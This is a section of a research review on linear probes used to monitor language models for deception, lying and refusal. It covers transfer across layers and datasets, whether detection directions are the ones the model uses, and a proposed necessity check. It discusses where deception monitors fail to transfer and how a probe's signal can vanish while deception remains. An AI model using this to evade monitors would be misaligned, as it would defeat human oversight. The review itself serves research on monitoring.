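The larger follow-up, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), does include a transfer test, in which probes trained on clean CIFAR-10 images were tested on corrupted ones. As the corruption got heavier, the choice of location mattered more and the best layer was earlier.

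The follow-up tested its nine language models only on data similar to the training data. Reading the residual stream 60% of the way through the model, instead of at the end, changed average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points. Reading the normalised vector that enters the feed-forward step at the same depth raised it by 2.0 to 3.5 points.

That second gain may come mostly from rescaling the activation rather than from new information. Normalisation in these models divides the vector by its size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, so the probe reads much the same activation on a different scale. As with standardising, this changes how strongly the penalty affects each direction. In the vision experiments, where Odonnat and colleagues standardised the activations first, the same location was best in only 9.3% of cases.

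### Other layers in language models

Middle layers aren't reliably more robust in language models. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports on probes that grade the language proficiency of learners' texts. Their average agreement with the true grades, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.587 on familiar collections of texts to 0.379 on new ones. In the larger models, probes on the middle layers performed best on familiar collections but lost accuracy on new ones. By contrast, truth probes in Llama 3.1 8B transferred well to negated statements only from the middle layers onward.

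Kumar tested whether deception probes transferred poorly between the three datasets because they read the wrong layer. The original probes read whichever layer was best for their source dataset. Kumar retrained them on the same source at the layer that was best for the target dataset. Average AUROC fell from 0.711 to 0.663 in the 12B model and from 0.602 to 0.574 in the 27B model.

The starting figures are puzzling, because they should equal the averages of the transfer scores reported earlier in the paper (0.575 and 0.418) but don't. The experiment also tried only one alternative layer for each pair of datasets, the one where a probe trained on the target did best. A probe trained on the source might transfer better at a different layer. So the result rules out a simple mismatch between the best layers, but some other layer might still have worked, as one apparently did for the styled replies.

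### What a practitioner can use

A designer can broaden the training data if they can name the situations the monitor will face and obtain labelled examples. A language model can easily write such examples for many concepts, but realistic examples of deception are harder to obtain. Kumar also planned a sandbagging dataset, but at most one example per model passed checks that the model knew the answer and had deliberately got it wrong.

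Changing the layer needs no new training data, and anyone who can run the model can record activations at every layer. Choosing a layer is hard because source accuracy is often close to perfect at most of them. A second labelled dataset can settle the choice, even if it isn't the target dataset. Ying and colleagues chose their layer in a similar way, but this didn't ensure transfer to their new lying datasets. Selecting a subspace by variance or by interpretation is the remaining option when there is only one labelled dataset and no way to get another.

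None of the studies in this section compares broader data or a different layer with subspace selection on the same source and target. Kumar used probes on the top components, styled test data and more than one layer, but reports the top-component probes only on plain replies. Yoo and Skapars used one source dataset and one layer throughout. The closest comparison is in the biography task, where SHIFT with retraining did about as well as training on balanced data. Deception lacks two advantages of that task, an obvious nuisance and balanced data that are easy to get.

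## Whether the best directions for reading are the ones the model uses

Another way to choose a subspace is to restrict the probe to directions that affect the model's behaviour. A direction that helps produce lies should stay informative wherever the model lies, whereas a feature of the source scenarios that only correlates with lying may stop doing so in a new setting.

This argument involves three separate properties of a direction: whether it predicts the label on new source examples, whether it transfers to the target, and whether the model uses it. The model uses a direction if changing the activations along it while the model runs changes the output. Prediction can be tested on held-out source data and transfer on labelled target data, but testing use requires an intervention. The selection rule assumes that directions the model uses will also predict and transfer.

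### Evidence for the rule

The best support for the rule comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). Huang and colleagues predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly, mostly on tasks whose steps are at least partly known. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two bounds, which involves comparing the price with each bound. To find where the activations hold an intermediate result, such as the outcome of one comparison, they searched for a subspace by swapping its contents between two prompts. If the subspace holds the result, the swap should change the answer in a predictable way.

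They trained linear probes on ordinary prompts to predict whether the answer was correct, then tested them on altered prompts. The table gives the AUROCs for probes on the causal subspace, on the last token of the prompt (a common default) and on background features with no role in the task's steps.

| Task and change | Causal | Last token | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price comparison, new currency format | 0.693 | 0.627 | 0.556 |
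| Price comparison, typos | 0.862 | 0.840 | 0.597 |
| Naming a recipient, new language | 0.806 | 0.607 | 0.541 |
| Naming a recipient, reworded | 0.665 | 0.444 | 0.749 |
| Recalling facts, new language | 0.910 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.917 | 0.858 | 0.837 |

On the price and fact tasks, the causal and last-token probes had equal AUROCs on ordinary prompts, so the causal probe's lead on the altered prompts doesn't come from an advantage it already had. However, the background probe did best on one of the six tests. On four further tests, with exam questions and instruction-following, the causal and last-token probes performed almost identically.

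A direction the model uses can also be a poor one to read. Some early-layer features strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness badly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not its final answer is correct. Their method also depends on knowing the task's steps, which are much harder to specify for deception than for comparing prices.

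### Why a good detector points away from the class difference

A detector can classify more accurately by tilting away from the class difference to cancel noise, as in Marks and Tegmark's example, so its weights may not show what the model uses. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is +2 for honest replies and −2 for lies, plus noise, and the second coordinate is only noise. The noise in each coordinate is the sum of a shared term with variance 9 and an independent term with variance 1.

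The class means differ only along the first coordinate, with Δμ = (4, 0). The best detector subtracts most of the second coordinate from the first, which cancels most of the noise they share.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker study a family of directions that runs between this kind of detector and the mean difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ_W is the within-class covariance, I is the identity matrix and λ is the constant added to each variance, as in the cruder alternative to whitening. The direction is the linear discriminant at λ = 0 and moves towards Δμ as λ grows. Let σ² be the average within-class variance per dimension, which is 10 in this example.

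| λ | Direction | AUROC | Cosine with Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, −9) | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| σ² | (20, −9) | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 10σ² | (110, −9) | 0.83 | 0.997 |
| no limit (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0.81 | 1 |

If the model's behaviour depends only on the first coordinate, moving the activation along (10, −9) has 74% of the effect of moving it the same distance along (1, 0). The best of these four directions for detection is therefore the weakest for steering.

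Multiplying the weights by the covariance can still recover the class difference. In the example, Σ_W times (10, −9) is (19, 0), which points along Δμ. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with brain recordings. According to *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology*, a decoder can give large weights to two correlated features when only one of them influences the neural signal.

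The example also shows how reading the direction the model uses could improve transfer. If the common noise has opposite signs in the target's two coordinates, subtracting the second coordinate adds noise instead of removing it. The AUROC along (10, −9) then falls to 0.69, while the AUROC along the mean difference stays at 0.81. But the mean difference isn't always the direction the model uses, since it also includes any spurious feature that separates the source classes.

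### Where detection and steering work best

Sadeghi and Becker tested this family on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B with two concepts, the truth of answers and the sentiment of reviews. They measured detection by AUROC on held-out examples, and steering by how much adding the direction shifted the model towards true answers or positive words. Steering more strongly also disturbs unrelated behaviour, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

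At the main layer, detection was best with λ at about one to three times σ², where the AUROC was 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was best with a much larger λ, between 10 and 316 times σ². For truthfulness, the direction at λ = σ² steered only 21–64% as strongly as the mean difference.

They repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model, for 60 combinations of layer, model and concept in total. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were, though the two ranges overlapped in four of these cases. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer in the intended direction. The 60 results share models and data, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent experiments.

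The geometry in the example explains much of this pattern. Sadeghi and Becker predicted each direction's steering effect by assuming that only the part of the push along Δμ changes behaviour. At the main layer, their predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or higher in all six combinations of model and concept. The predictions were too low for Gemma, and for sentiment in the other two models, so other parts of the push can also affect behaviour.

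For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better than the mean difference. When the probe and the steering test used the same texts, this gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. Even so, the directions that detected sentiment best were further from the mean difference than the directions that steered best.

The study tests transfer between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text, but not between truthfulness datasets, because all its truthfulness data came from TruthfulQA. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUROC. The transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of their steering effect, a smaller share than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. This doesn't support the idea that directions which control behaviour are more stable. However, AUROC and steering effects are hard to compare, and the maps may have caused part of the loss.

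### Larger gaps, and a restriction that costs little

The gap between a direction's detection and steering performance can be much larger. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compares directions of equal length for discouraging tool use in Llama-3.1-70B. Average tool use was 1.235 when steering with a linear probe that had an AUROC of 1.000, 0.235 with the mean difference, and 1.755 with a probe trained on shuffled labels.

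Conversely, a direction that steers a model can be a mediocre detector. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the direction that steered a model towards refusal separated fake cases from real ones with an AUROC of about 0.7, while a dedicated detector reached 1.000. Confining the probe to the steering direction would have removed most of its advantage over guessing.

A larger subspace may avoid this loss. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) comes close to testing the selection rule by confining linear probes to the 8 to 128 directions with the largest downstream effects. The restricted probes steered much better than ordinary ones and detected concepts almost as well, but similar detection isn't evidence of better transfer.

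### Steering with general and domain-specific truth directions

The truthfulness spectrum study more directly compares how well a direction transfers across domains with whether the model uses it. Ying and colleagues used stratified INLP to extract one general truth direction, which works well as a probe across domains, and 14 domain-specific ones, then steered Llama-8B with them.

The test used 1,024 factual questions from a verified version of SimpleQA. For each question, they paired the correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

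log P(a⁺ | question) − log P(a⁻ | question)

They then added a multiple of each direction to the output of the feed-forward step at layer 15 and measured how this gap changed. The domain-specific directions widened it by 0.05 on average, and the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, these changes multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93 respectively.

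The effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer (about +0.10 and −0.11 for the tenth of questions where it was most confident) and minimal when it favoured the wrong one. So the domain-specific directions mostly reinforced correct answers instead of correcting mistakes. They did this mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

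Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, which suits most of the domain-specific directions, while the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. In support of this, the direction specific to sycophantic lies did even more harm than the general one. The second is that perhaps only the domain-specific directions, which they suggest combine to form general ones, influence the output. A general direction would then be useful for monitoring but not for steering.

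The test can't distinguish between these explanations. It used one model, one layer, one kind of question and a single general direction, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the effects were modest. They also extracted all the directions with trained probes, and Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that mean differences from the same data might have steered the model better.

A different general truth direction did affect a model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* tests t_G, the general direction from the truth and polarity model, on Gemma-2-9B. The prompts told Gemma to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and deleting t_G from the activations at one layer changed 18.1% of the answers.

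The same study split the activations into SAE features. Deleting the 16 features most aligned with t_G changed about 6% of the answers. Deleting 16 features that were both well aligned with t_G and influential on the output, as measured by gradients, moved the probe's score less but changed about 12% of the answers. Deleting a random set changed about 1%. The features that most affect a probe's score can therefore differ from those that most affect the model's answers.

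Deleting the features didn't make the model more honest. In one test on 800 statements, deleting the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The results come from one model and one layer, but they show that a direction can be general and still affect the output.

### A proposed necessity check

Most of these experiments add a direction to the model's activations, and a large enough addition can change the model's behaviour even if it doesn't normally use that direction. A 2026 forum proposal therefore recommends a necessity check for probes that developers intend to use for control, in which they delete the direction while the model runs and see whether the behaviour becomes less common. If nothing changes, the model may not have depended on that direction.

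The supporting experiments covered refusal and sycophancy in four model families. Nearly all the directions detected the behaviour well, and adding them could steer the model. Deleting them gave less consistent results:

| Model and behaviour | Deleting the mean difference | Deleting the logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | reduced it | reduced it |
| Gemma 2, refusal | raised it by 3 percentage points | reduced it |
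| Llama 3, sycophancy | reduced it | no effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | failed to reduce it | failed at three of four checkpoints |

The mean difference is thought to fail when it includes a confound, such as formality, that varies within the classes and correlates with the label. The remedy is to remove the largest within-class principal component and recompute the difference. In Gemma, deleting the recomputed direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points.

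The full procedure uses the recomputed direction only if its cosine with the original is below 0.80. It then requires a statistically clear drop in the behaviour after deletion. Across 22 cases, it found a working direction in all 17 where one existed and gave a warning in the other five. But the threshold came from the same data, so these figures don't show how well the procedure would work on new models or behaviours.

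A failed check is also hard to interpret, because later parts of the model might rebuild the deleted signal, or the deletion might leave much of the concept in place, as one round of INLP can. In the two-coordinate example, deleting the best detector, (10, −9), leaves two thirds of the distance between the class means, which the model could still use. The null result for sycophancy with logistic regression could have a similar cause, since deleting the mean difference did reduce sycophancy in the same model.

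A necessity check is more important for control than for monitoring. A monitor can work by reading a reliable by-product of deception that has no effect on the reply, but that signal might disappear after further training while the deception remains. The check can reveal this risk, but testing whether the probe works in a new setting still requires data from that setting.

### The deception components

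No one has causally tested the principal components selected for deception probes, so the gains that Yoo and Skapars report are evidence only of transfer.

One could test this by deleting the 19 judge-selected components while the model plays the insider trader, and comparing the rate of deceptive reports with the rate after deleting 19 random components. Choosing random components that match the selected ones in variance would help rule out general damage to the model. A drop in deception specific to the selected components would show that the model uses something in that subspace. If the rate didn't change, the probe's good results on insider trading report would still be valid, because transfer doesn't require the model to use what the probe reads.
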